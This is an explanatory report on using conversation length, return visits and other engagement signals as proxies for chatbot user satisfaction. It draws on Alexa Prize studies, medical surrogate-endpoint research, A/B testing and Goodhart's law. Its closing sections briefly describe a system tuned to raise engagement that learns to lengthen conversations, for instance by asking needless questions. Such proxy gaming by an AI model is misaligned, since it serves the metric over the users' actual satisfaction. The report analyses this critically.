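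### How length correlates with ratings

Three teams calculated the correlation between conversation length and rating for their own chatbots. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) covers Alana, a 2017 finalist. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) and *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cover chatbots that competed in 2018.

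| Study | Conversations | Correlation of length with rating | Pairs in which the longer conversation has the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 5,044 rated | 0.095 | 53% |
| Shalyminov and colleagues | Over 100,000 rated | 0.11 | 54% |
| Fang | 68,453 rated, with at least three user turns | 0.15 | 55% |
| Bowden and colleagues | Over 10,000 in total | 0.18 | 56% |

The last column comes from the normal model for random pairs, where chance gives 50%. Shalyminov et al. and Choi et al. concluded that length and rating were unrelated, but with this many conversations even a correlation of 0.095, though very weak, is clearly different from zero. The weakness is striking because the rating question was about talking to the chatbot again, which is closer to engagement than a question about satisfaction would have been.

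Venkatesh and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.81 between median duration and ratings in the 2017 competition. They don't say what each data point was, but a median summarizes a group of conversations, most likely all those with one chatbot. Their significance tests also suggest groups, because they marked a correlation of 0.40 as significant and one of 0.37 as not significant. That fits roughly 20 to 30 data points and rules out hundreds of thousands.

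The 0.81 correlation means that chatbots with longer conversations had higher average ratings. The four correlations in the table compare conversations with the same chatbot, where length also depends on factors such as how much time the user has. Averaging thousands of conversations cancels out most of these differences between users. Chatbots with longer conversations probably also made fewer mistakes, since the share of incorrect or irrelevant responses had a correlation of −0.88 with ratings.

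Ratings of single conversations remained hard to predict even with more information. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 conversations to predict each conversation's rating from the words used, the duration, the number of turns and the response times. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings.

### Why the relation is weak

Fang found that most very short conversations began because the device wrongly thought someone had asked to chat, and therefore left out conversations with fewer than three user turns. The other teams may have treated such cases differently. That could explain part of the gap between 0.095 and 0.15, which is too large to be chance.

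Shalyminov and colleagues found that some extremely long conversations consisted of users repeating themselves. Venkatesh and colleagues had read a random sample of conversations and considered this kind of problem negligible. But even rare extreme cases can affect Pearson's r, which every team that named its coefficient used. A rank correlation would be a useful check.

The average rating of Stanford University's 2020 chatbot entry rose with the number of turns at first, then fell in the longest conversations. Its builders suspected that users got bored once the chatbot ran out of new material. A single correlation coefficient doesn't show this pattern, because the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

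Finally, different activities take different numbers of turns. Bowden and colleagues compared four parts of their chatbot, SlugBot:

| Activity | Average rating of conversations that included it | Average turns spent on it | Average time spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3.62 | 8.5 | 106 seconds |
| Games | 3.20 | 15.3 | 104 seconds |
| Chat about a topic | 3.12 | 14.7 | 102 seconds |
| Search and factual questions | 3.01 | 5.3 | 45 seconds |

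Stories had the highest ratings, although they took little more than half as many turns as games. They took about as much time as games because the chatbot talked for longer in each turn. A developer who counted turns would therefore underrate stories, and one who measured time would see almost no difference between stories, games and chat. However, users rated whole conversations and partly chose their own activities, so those who asked for stories may have been easier to please.

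In a follow-up, 16 people used SlugBot in a laboratory for 20 to 30 minutes. They liked the stories and games, but almost all found the chatbot too controlling in ordinary chat. So conversation length partly reflected how hard the chatbot pushed the conversation forward.

### Training a chatbot on length

Despite the correlation of 0.11, Shalyminov and colleagues managed to use conversation length as a training signal. Their chatbot, Alana, was a collection of smaller bots that each proposed a response to the user's message, and a program called a ranker chose one. Training a ranker requires examples of good and bad responses, and the team wanted to know whether length would work as well as ratings for identifying them.

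They first looked at how length and ratings related to what users said during the conversation. They counted the turns in which users praised the chatbot or complained, and found these correlations:

| | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with positive remarks | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Turns with negative remarks | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The team considered the 0.67 correlation promising, but longer conversations have more room for remarks of every kind, which is why length also correlated with complaints (0.49). To show that longer conversations are better, the team would have had to compare remarks per turn.

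In the table, conversations with more complaints appear to have slightly higher ratings, but this pattern disappears when length is held constant. The partial correlation with ratings is then about 0.05 for positive remarks and −0.02 for negative ones. Both have the expected sign but are tiny. Users' remarks during a conversation were therefore almost as poor a guide to their rating as its length was.

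For the training data, the team labelled responses from long conversations as good and responses from short ones as bad. They made a second set using ratings instead of length, with responses from conversations rated 4 or 5 labelled good and those from conversations rated 1 or 2 labelled bad. Each set had 500,000 examples. Every response got the label of its whole conversation, so a dull answer in a long conversation counted as good. The team expected such errors to average out over many conversations. They also removed the longest 5% of conversations and those with fewer than three turns, because many of these were repetitive or accidental.

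The test used 24,982 responses that users had followed with a phrase such as "that's pretty cool" or "you're funny". For each one, the ranker had to distinguish the praised response from a randomly chosen one, so guessing would be right half the time. The test did not use length or ratings.

| Ranker | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 48% |
| Simple linear model, trained on length | 74% |
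| Simple linear model, trained on ratings | 77% |
| Neural network, trained on length | 82% |
| Neural network, trained on ratings | 85% |
| Neural network, trained on length with more data | 87% |

Ratings worked better than conversation length when both training sets were the same size. Length worked better only with more examples, up to a million, but those were free because every conversation has a length. Shalyminov and colleagues concluded that developers no longer need expensive ratings to train such a system.

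The result shows that a signal can be nearly useless for judging one conversation and still be useful across many. If amusing facts appear more often in long conversations than in short ones, a ranker can learn to prefer them from hundreds of thousands of examples. The ratings were just as weak a signal of how a single conversation went, with a correlation of only 0.11 with praise, and they also produced a good ranker.

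However, the test was easier than the ranker's real job. A random response often makes no sense in the conversation, whereas Alana's ranker had to choose among several candidates written for the same message. Praise is also a narrow measure, since users are more likely to applaud a joke than a sensible follow-up question. Shalyminov and colleagues did not report whether users gave higher ratings to conversations run by the ranker trained on length, which would have been the most direct test. They also used hand-set rules to filter out the worst long conversations, but a system that keeps learning from length could learn to prolong conversations in ways the rules don't catch.

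### Who leaves a rating?

All these correlations cover only conversations that users rated. In the 2017 competition, that was fewer than half, according to Shalyminov and colleagues. Fang's share was 43%, even after excluding the shortest conversations. Other systems get far fewer ratings. For *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features*, Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2023) studied an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs that about 10% of users rated. The share was about 5% for a programming agent, an AI system that carries out coding tasks for its users, which Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) describe in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*

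Missing ratings can create a correlation where none exists. Imagine 1,000 conversations, half of them short and half long, with half of the users in each group satisfied. Length and satisfaction are unrelated. But suppose users who quickly get what they want tend to leave without a word, so that the share who give a rating varies:

| Conversation | Users | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
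| Short, satisfied | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Short, dissatisfied | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| Long, satisfied | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Long, dissatisfied | 250 | 20% | 50 |

Among the rated conversations, 67% of the long ones and 25% of the short ones are satisfying, and the correlation between length and satisfaction is 0.41. With other response rates, the rated conversations could show no relation where one exists, or show the reverse of the real one.

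Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions in their own data, which covered 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. Of 15 features, only the number of user messages differed more than slightly. A randomly chosen rated session would have more user messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time.

The timing of the rating requests could explain this. A request appeared each time the agent finished a piece of work, so longer sessions had more of them. If users responded to 1% of requests, a session with five requests would have a 5% chance of getting at least one rating, and one with 20 would have an 18% chance. Long sessions would be over-represented among rated sessions even if their users were no more willing to rate. Asking once per session, at a random point or at the end, would reduce this problem.

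### When a short conversation is a success

A user who leaves a social chat early has usually lost interest or has something else to do, but one who leaves a task early may already have what they came for. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs one answer, and a second question may mean that the first answer was unclear. In tasks, longer conversations can therefore correlate with lower satisfaction, as PARADISE assumes.

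The sign of the correlation also depends on the task. The cooking and repair assistant reads out instructions one step at a time, so completing a recipe takes many turns. Ferreira and colleagues trained a model to tell good ratings (4 or 5) from the rest using 1,681 rated conversations. Reading more steps and finishing the task predicted a good rating, while failures to answer and a high number of searches predicted a bad one. Each of these adds turns, so a user who completes a recipe and a user who never finds one can both have 15-turn conversations.

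Ferreira and colleagues' best model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 54% for always predicting a good rating. They then read 50 of its mistakes. In 12, the model had predicted a bad rating because the user stopped early, even though they had found or started a task. Some of these people may have needed only the list of ingredients. In another nine, the user had started the wrong task and kept saying "next step". The model treated this as progress, but the user gave a low rating.

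### Predicting satisfaction from patterns of behaviour

Since conversations of the same length can succeed or fail, researchers have tried combining length with other behaviour. Choi and colleagues gave their model the words of each Alexa Prize conversation and 51 behavioural measurements, such as pauses, changes of topic and repeated words. The model correctly classified 73% of 93 test conversations as satisfying or not, compared with about 60% for always guessing the more common outcome. With so few conversations, the true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower.

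They also tried to predict satisfaction after every turn. Annotators labelled each turn in the test conversations, but most of the training labels came from simple rules, such as treating four or more turns on one topic as a sign of satisfaction. A simpler model used only behaviour and was apparently trained on these rule-based labels. Its most informative measurement was the longest time the user had taken to reply. Choi and colleagues suggest that people hesitate when they don't understand a response or don't know how to answer it. Behaviour also helps to interpret ambiguous remarks. "I am done" probably signals annoyance after several failures, but after a few good exchanges it may just mean that the user has finished.

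Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) of Google DeepMind took this further in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, using a model that does not use the words directly. They collected about 2,100 conversations between paid participants and an AI assistant. Participants chose their own tasks, wrote down their goal and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Software converted each message into a position in an abstract space where messages with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers then measured each conversation's path through this space, including how far it strayed from the goal, how often the assistant repeated itself and how abruptly the subject changed. They added message timing and the number of turns.

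Longer conversations went with lower satisfaction. Each additional turn lowered the expected rating by 0.08 points, or about 0.4 points for five turns, after adjusting for how generously each person rated. The size of the effect varied with the task:

| Task | Change in satisfaction per additional turn |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | −0.11 |
| Learning | −0.09 |
| Accessibility support | −0.07 |
| Creative work | No significant linear effect |

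The figures for troubleshooting and learning do not differ significantly. The lack of a detected effect in creative work is also weak evidence that length matters less there, since a smaller group of conversations can miss a real effect. The ordering still makes sense, because a person with a broken printer wants to be finished, while someone inventing a story may enjoy trying out ideas.

The results also don't show that ending conversations sooner would please users. People who don't get what they need keep trying, so dissatisfaction can make conversations longer. The data on repeated answers support this reading. Satisfaction was about half a point lower when the similarity between the assistant's two most similar answers was 0.1 higher, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Length may explain part of that relation, because a conversation with more answers is more likely to contain two similar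 ones.

To test the whole set of measurements, Gooding and Grefenstette took pairs of conversations with different ratings and had three models predict which one the user preferred.

| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Patterns of interaction | 68% |
| Full text, read by a language model | 70% |
| Both | 80% |

The first two results do not differ significantly. Combining patterns and text improved the result, which suggests that the pattern of a conversation contains information that a language model does not extract from the text. Patterns alone did better than text for creative tasks (74% against 68%), but text did better for accessibility support (75% against 71%), where users tend to say more openly whether they are satisfied.

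These figures might not hold for a commercial assistant. Several measurements depend on the goal that participants wrote down, and ordinary users do not supply one. The transcripts also contained at most ten turns, so the results do not extend to conversations that last for hours.

Chen and colleagues use predictions to supplement ratings instead of replacing them. Their model estimates satisfaction with the programming agent from features such as the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent submitted finished code near the end. They apply it to all sessions and correct the average:

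estimate = average rating + λ · (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ is larger when the predictions track the ratings closely. Suppose the average rating is 4.07, λ is 1, and the average prediction is 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.9 for unrated ones (only the 4.07 is a real figure). The estimate is 4.07 + (3.9 − 4.0) = 3.97. If the model's predictions are too high by the same amount in every session, the error cancels in the subtraction.

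When Chen and colleagues compared versions of the agent, this method gave confidence intervals almost 40% narrower on average than ratings alone did. But it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and the difference in message counts casts some doubt on that. If the assumption is wrong, the narrower intervals could be centred on the wrong value.

### Do satisfied users come back?

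A return visit seems a better sign of satisfaction than a long conversation, because the user has had time to reconsider and chooses to come back. But return visits also depend on how often people need the system. Someone whose tap no longer leaks has no reason to consult a repair assistant the next day, while a programmer whose new code keeps crashing may return within the hour.

The Alexa Prize data weakly suggest that returning users are not the most satisfied ones. Venkatesh and colleagues separated out "frequent users", who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice. The device chose among 15 chatbots at random, so someone would need about five conversations to have an even chance of meeting one of them again. Frequent users had therefore come back to the service repeatedly. They gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3.0 for all users.

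The comparison does not show that people become less satisfied as they return. Frequent users may have been stricter from the beginning, or they may have learned what to expect from a good chatbot and marked the others down. Researchers would have to follow the same people's ratings over time to distinguish these explanations. Frequent users still largely agreed with everyone else about which chatbots were better, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.93.

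Other evidence links satisfaction only loosely to returning. In the cooking experiment by Vedula and colleagues, interesting facts raised satisfaction far more than they raised the number of returning users. Kang and colleagues asked only whether visitors intended to talk to the robot again and did not record whether they did. Many sets of rated conversations also contain too few returning users to test the link. Of the 5,044 rated conversations that Choi and colleagues used, 4,811 came from different people.

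A company could test whether satisfied users return more often by asking a random sample of users for a rating and recording who returns within the next month. It would have to compare people with similar needs, such as those who cook every day, and include users who ignored the rating request. It should also record why people came back, since a user who returns to complain about an earlier answer also adds to the visit count.

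## When can an engagement measure stand in for satisfaction?

Most of the correlations so far compare individual dialogues, but developers usually have to decide which of two versions of an assistant would satisfy users more. A measure can correlate with satisfaction across dialogues and still lead developers to choose the less satisfying version.

### More interest, less satisfaction

In this invented example, two film assistants have four conversations each, and users rate their interest from 1 to 3 and their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

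| Assistant | (Interest, satisfaction) in each conversation | Average interest | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 4), (2, 4), (3, 5) | 2 | 4 |
| B | (2, 2), (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 2.75 | 2.75 |

For each assistant, one more point of interest goes with exactly one more point of satisfaction, so Pearson's r is 1. Across all eight conversations, r is 0.18, which is weak but positive. A developer who chose the more interesting assistant would pick B, whose users are 1.25 points less satisfied, perhaps because B describes every film vividly but recommends worse ones.

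The pooled correlation does not show this because it combines two relations. The sum of products in the formula for r is 0.875, made up of 2.75 from differences within each assistant and −1.875 from the difference between them. Only the second, negative part matters for choosing an assistant. More data with the same pattern would not help, because the correlations would stay the same.

A measure can also be better at predicting ratings of single responses than at ranking systems. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares automatic quality scores with human ratings. On one dataset, BERTScore had the highest correlation with ratings of single responses but ranked systems poorly. GRADE had a lower correlation with those ratings but ranked the systems about as well as the best score did. Averaging over many responses removes much of the noise in a score, as it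 did for conversation length in the Alexa Prize.

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reports how well three measures reproduced the ranking of film recommenders and similar systems by users' own satisfaction. Kendall's τ was 0.78 for reward divided by dialogue length, 0.67 for the success rate and 0.32 for a measure based on the number of recommendation rounds. If there were no ties, the measures ordered about 89%, 83% and 66% of pairs of systems the same way as users' satisfaction did. For the same reward, a longer dialogue lowers the score on the best of the three measures, whereas it raises the score on many engagement measures.

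Even a high correlation between engagement and satisfaction across systems may not be enough to justify using engagement as a proxy for satisfaction. A stronger team's chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes, covers more subjects and has longer conversations. But a developer who makes a chatbot end every reply with a question may lengthen conversations without improving anything else. The developer needs to know whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. Medical researchers have studied the same kind of problem for decades.

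### Surrogate endpoints

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome doctors care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival, usually because it is available sooner. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a measurement a surrogate. A test of whether two treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome.

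Three conditions make this possible, and each has a counterpart for conversational systems:

| Condition in a trial | Counterpart for an assistant | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is related to the outcome | More engaged users are more satisfied | Users stay longer because they can't get an answer |
| Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment | Equally engaged users are equally satisfied with both versions | One version makes more mistakes, but users talk to it for just as long |
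| The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average outcome | When a new version changes engagement, average satisfaction changes too | Gains for some users exactly cancel losses for others |

The second condition is the strictest. In a simplified form, with S for satisfaction, E for engagement and V for the version, it is

P(S | E, V) = P(S | E)

The two film assistants violate it when E is rated interest. Users with an interest of 3 give A a 5 and B a 3, and users with an interest of 2 give A a 4 and B a 2, so A scores two points higher than B at both levels of interest.

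This condition is also hard to confirm, because finding no difference between the versions doesn't prove that there is none. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of turns might be a reasonable proxy when developers add new subjects to a chatbot, but a poor one when they change how often it asks questions.

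### How a better proxy can go with a worse outcome

After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice on patients whose heartbeat recordings showed that the drugs had already reduced the irregular beats, the surrogate for risk of death. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3%) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

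Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. They showed that it can occur even if the surrogate itself has a positive effect on the outcome, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in other ways. In the simplest case, the effects add up:

total effect = a · b + c

Here a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and c is the treatment's effect by all other routes. Suppose a new version of a film assistant writes livelier descriptions. Interest rises by 0.5 points (a), and each point of interest adds 0.4 points of satisfaction (b), for a gain of 0.2. But the descriptions leave out practical details such as subtitles, which lowers satisfaction by 0.5 points (c). Satisfaction falls by 0.3 points overall, even though more interested users are still more satisfied within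 each version.

No correlation within one version can reveal c. Medical researchers therefore collect several randomised trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this trial-level surrogacy, as opposed to individual-level surrogacy, which is the relation among patients. They give two examples from breast cancer:

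| Surrogate | Outcome | Data | Relation among patients | R² across trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour found after drug treatment before surgery | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | Rate of events 56% lower in patients without a tumour | 0.03 |
| Survival without the disease returning | Overall survival | 8 trials, 21,480 patients | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 |

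Both surrogates are closely related to the outcome among patients, but only the second predicts which treatments work. The 0.03 estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval reaching 0.25, because it comes from only 12 trials of rather different treatments.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such gaps that could all apply to conversations. The treatment may act by another route, like c above. Something else may influence both measurements, as when healthier patients do better on both, or when people with a free evening talk longer and give higher ratings. Finally, doctors may react to the surrogate by giving stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain, which shrinks the difference in survival. A company that transfers customers to a human agent when they lose interest would shrink the difference in satisfaction in the same way.

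### Checks across product experiments

A randomised A/B test is the counterpart of a clinical trial. To validate an engagement measure, a company would need many A/B tests that recorded both engagement and users' satisfaction. Most published checks instead compare one engagement measure with another.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that the short-term and long-term effects of a change usually have the same sign. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But reversals were more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When Bing deliberately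 made its search results less relevant, users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, then gradually came back less often.

The reversals matter for conversational systems because a better answer is a change in quality. But Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may have a similar problem, and none of their examples has user satisfaction as the target.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports a similar check for AI-assisted search. It compares a measure of successful searches, which can include searches without a click, with sessions per user. The two measures agreed on direction in seven of 12 experiments and disagreed in one, while four were inconclusive. If the success measure were no better than a coin toss, the two would agree in at least seven of the eight conclusive experiments about 3.5% of the time. The paper cautions that agreement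 with an engagement measure doesn't prove that either measure captures satisfaction.

### Predicting engagement at Meta

The most detailed check for a conversational assistant comes from Meta. An A/B test there takes seven days and uses traffic that other teams also want, so Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict the results before any user saw the new version. Their method has four steps:

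1. They trained a classifier on logged conversations to estimate the chance that the user would return for a new session within six hours.
2. They had each candidate version respond to the same 4,832 conversation excerpts, scored the responses with the classifier and compared the average with that of the current version.
3. They converted this difference into a predicted change in engagement, using a weighted sum of four features. One of the features was whether the candidate's underlying model belonged to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.
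4. They compared the prediction with the change in engagement that the A/B test measured over seven days.

The third step is the calibration. Li and colleagues fitted its weights to past experiments and then froze them. For each comparison, the method either called an increase or a decrease, or made no call if its interval around the prediction included zero. A call was correct if the A/B test found a significant change in the same direction. F1 combines the share of calls that were correct with the share of significant changes that the method found:

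F1 = 2 · correct calls / (all calls + all significant changes)

The study covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The strictest test uses the last 113, from eight experiments that ran after the freeze. In these, 68 changes were significant.

| Comparisons | Method | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| | Full method | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
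| 35 between different tiers | Classifier score alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Full method | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within the same tier | Classifier score alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Full method | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The remaining calls concerned changes that were not significant in the A/B test.

Almost the entire improvement comes from comparisons between model tiers, where the classifier score was nearly always wrong. An earlier batch of 90 comparisons from five experiments had the same pattern. In all 22 comparisons between tiers, the classifier scored the candidate higher than the current version, but engagement fell. The tier label alone was enough to correct the direction. This resembles the example of assistants A and B, where a score derived from individual conversations can rank systems in the wrong order. The parallel is incomplete because Li and colleagues don't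 report how accurate the classifier was for individual conversations.

Within a tier, the full method was only 3.7 points better than the classifier score, and resampling the experiments gave a range from 0 to 11.1 points. Yet Meta uses the method mainly to choose among training checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) and among system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), and most of these comparisons are within one tier. The method is still useful there because it never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but the A/B test did not confirm 17 of the 42 changes it predicted.

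The figure of 81.1% also depends on a few large experiments. One experiment supplied 36 of the 113 comparisons, and comparisons in the same experiment can share a control group. If each experiment counts equally, F1 is 63.0% for the full method and 16.0% for the classifier alone. Li and colleagues made each prediction before its experiment ran, but chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after seeing the results.

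On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the full method had an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other evaluation tools at Meta had 46.7%. Some of those tools were AI models acting as judges. Their low scores could mean that good answers and engaging answers differ, or that the judges were poor.

The study shows that a company can predict engagement reasonably well in advance. It contains no satisfaction ratings, so it can't show that the more engaging version was the better one. A user may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not user welfare and that nobody should use their prediction to decide on a launch.

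### Testing a proposed proxy

A company that wants to use engagement as a proxy for satisfaction could test it in six steps.

1. **Name the target and the decision.** The target might be how satisfied users are with an answer a day later, and the decision might be which of two prompts to use. The company also has to choose one engagement signal, because different signals can move apart. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a randomised deployment that increased the share of users who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points but left the time they spent in conversation unchanged.

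2. **Collect users' own ratings from a random sample.** Other people's judgements are a weak substitute. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* examines 33 dialogues in which the user's and an annotator's ratings differed by at least two points, and the main reason was how much patience each had with long or short responses. For the AI-written summaries above search results, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that automatic quality scores correlated only weakly with users' satisfaction. Fixed rules about what a user's behaviour means did not carry over from ordinary search either.

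3. **Check agreement within users.** Suppose a talkative, generous user rates a 20-turn conversation 4 and a 10-turn one 5, while a terse, strict user rates a six-turn conversation 2 and a two-turn one 3. Across the four conversations, length and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.50, although both users preferred their shorter conversation. Subtracting each user's averages before calculating the correlation removes this error.

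4. **Check agreement across randomised changes.** For each past A/B test, the company compares the change in engagement with the change in satisfaction, and counts how often they have the same sign.

5. **Set guard measures.** These are measures that must not get worse while engagement rises, such as the share of wrong answers, the number of repeated requests and the satisfaction of smaller groups of users. Li and colleagues note that a version which helps an under-represented group may barely change average engagement, so the company should examine such groups separately.

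6. **Repeat the test after every large change**, such as a new model or a new kind of user. In advanced colorectal cancer, survival without the disease progressing once predicted treatments' effects on overall survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients could by then receive other effective drugs after their disease progressed.

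*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) justifies link clicks as a measure of success partly because users who click are more likely to return than those who give a thumbs-up. Clicks are also more plentiful than ratings, since users rate fewer than 2% of the reports these tools write. But a researcher with a lot of reading to do will click more and return more whether or not the reports are good.

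The fourth step requires the most data. A company needs about 1,570 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of 0.1 standard deviations. If 5% of users respond, it must ask about 31,400 people per version. It also needs many experiments. If engagement and satisfaction moved in the same direction in all of ten independent experiments, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 30 experiments, the limit falls to about 10%.

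Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one version happens to get a more cheerful group of users, both its engagement and its satisfaction will be higher even if the versions are identical. Over many experiments with small effects, these accidents create a correlation between the two measured changes. Sigerson and colleagues list several remedies, one of which is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves and measure the change in engagement in one half and the change in satisfaction in the other, so that the same accident no longer affects both.

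A company with enough past experiments can also combine several signals. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) presents a method for finding their best weights from a history of A/B tests. But workshop participants generally trusted a proxy only for the class of experiments it came from. A formula based on notification tests could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm.

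### How much evidence does each use need?

A proxy that fails this test may still be good enough for some purposes. The evidence needed depends on what happens when the proxy is wrong.

| Use | Consequence of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty conversations | A reviewer reads a conversation that was fine, or misses a bad one | Agreement across dialogues |
| Ranking candidates for an A/B test | A good version may never reach users | Agreement across versions of the same kind |
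| Deciding on a launch | All users get a worse version | A randomised test with users' own ratings and guard measures |
| Training | The system learns behaviour that raises the proxy but not satisfaction | All of the above, repeated on the trained system |

An engagement measure needs the least evidence behind it when it is used to find faults, because a person checks the result. If 5% of all conversations are bad but 20% of those with a repeated request are, reviewers who start with repeated requests will find four times as many bad conversations per hour as reviewers who choose at random. A modest correlation is enough for this. The reviewers should also read some conversations at random, or they won't learn what kinds of failure the measure misses.

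The evidence for rated interest arousal is only at this lowest level, because Siro and colleagues compared dialogues between people, not two versions of a system. It is a doubtful choice even for finding faults, since it was a poor indicator of unsatisfactory dialogues in their 2023 study.

A proxy used for ranking has to be accurate for the candidates that developers compare. Meta's classifier score was moderately accurate within a model tier and almost always wrong between tiers, so a team that had tested it only within tiers would have trusted it too much. Ranking errors are also hard to notice, because a rejected version never gets an A/B test. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the lowest-ranked candidates instead of discarding them automatically.

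Developers sometimes base launch decisions mainly on engagement, even though these decisions affect everyone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of engaging chatbots, reports A/B tests for every model update with two main indicators of success, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of users who were active, averaged over the days of the test, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all.

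These indicators can mislead even as measures of engagement. Suppose 50 out of 100 users talk to the old version for ten minutes each. With the new version, the same 50 talk for ten minutes, and ten others try it for four. Depth, the average time per active user, falls from 10 to 9 minutes, although nobody talks less. Neither indicator shows whether the ten newcomers liked it. Since the company is already running a randomised test, it could ask a random sample of users in both groups for a rating at little extra cost.

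Training a system on an engagement measure requires the strongest evidence, because training changes which responses the system produces. The system may learn to raise engagement by producing responses unlike any in the experiments that developers used to check the proxy. Past agreement between engagement and satisfaction may not hold for those responses, so developers have to keep comparing engagement to users' own ratings after training.

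## What happens when a system is tuned to raise engagement?

Tuning a system to raise engagement can weaken or even reverse the relation between engagement and satisfaction that made engagement a useful proxy. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The examples here imagine a film assistant whose developers want longer conversations.

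| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing cases with a high proxy also chooses cases where the proxy is too high by chance | Some conversations are long because the user has a free evening |
| Extremal | Very high values of the proxy come from unusual cases, where the usual relation doesn't hold | In the longest conversations, users repeat a request that the assistant keeps misunderstanding |
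| Causal | A change raises the proxy without improving the target | The assistant asks needless questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A contractor who earns money per message adds a quiz |

### Choosing by an imperfect proxy

Even if nobody manipulates anything, choosing conversations for high engagement is expected to raise satisfaction by fewer standard deviations than engagement. Suppose the two are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.6, and a developer picks conversations two standard deviations above average in engagement. Their expected satisfaction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 7% of these conversations are below average in satisfaction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, since tall players are better on average but the tallest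 is rarely the best.

The gap widens as the selection gets stricter. If a system writes several responses and sends the one with the highest engagement score, the same correlation gives these averages, in standard deviations above the mean:

| Responses to choose from | Engagement score of the chosen response | Its expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |

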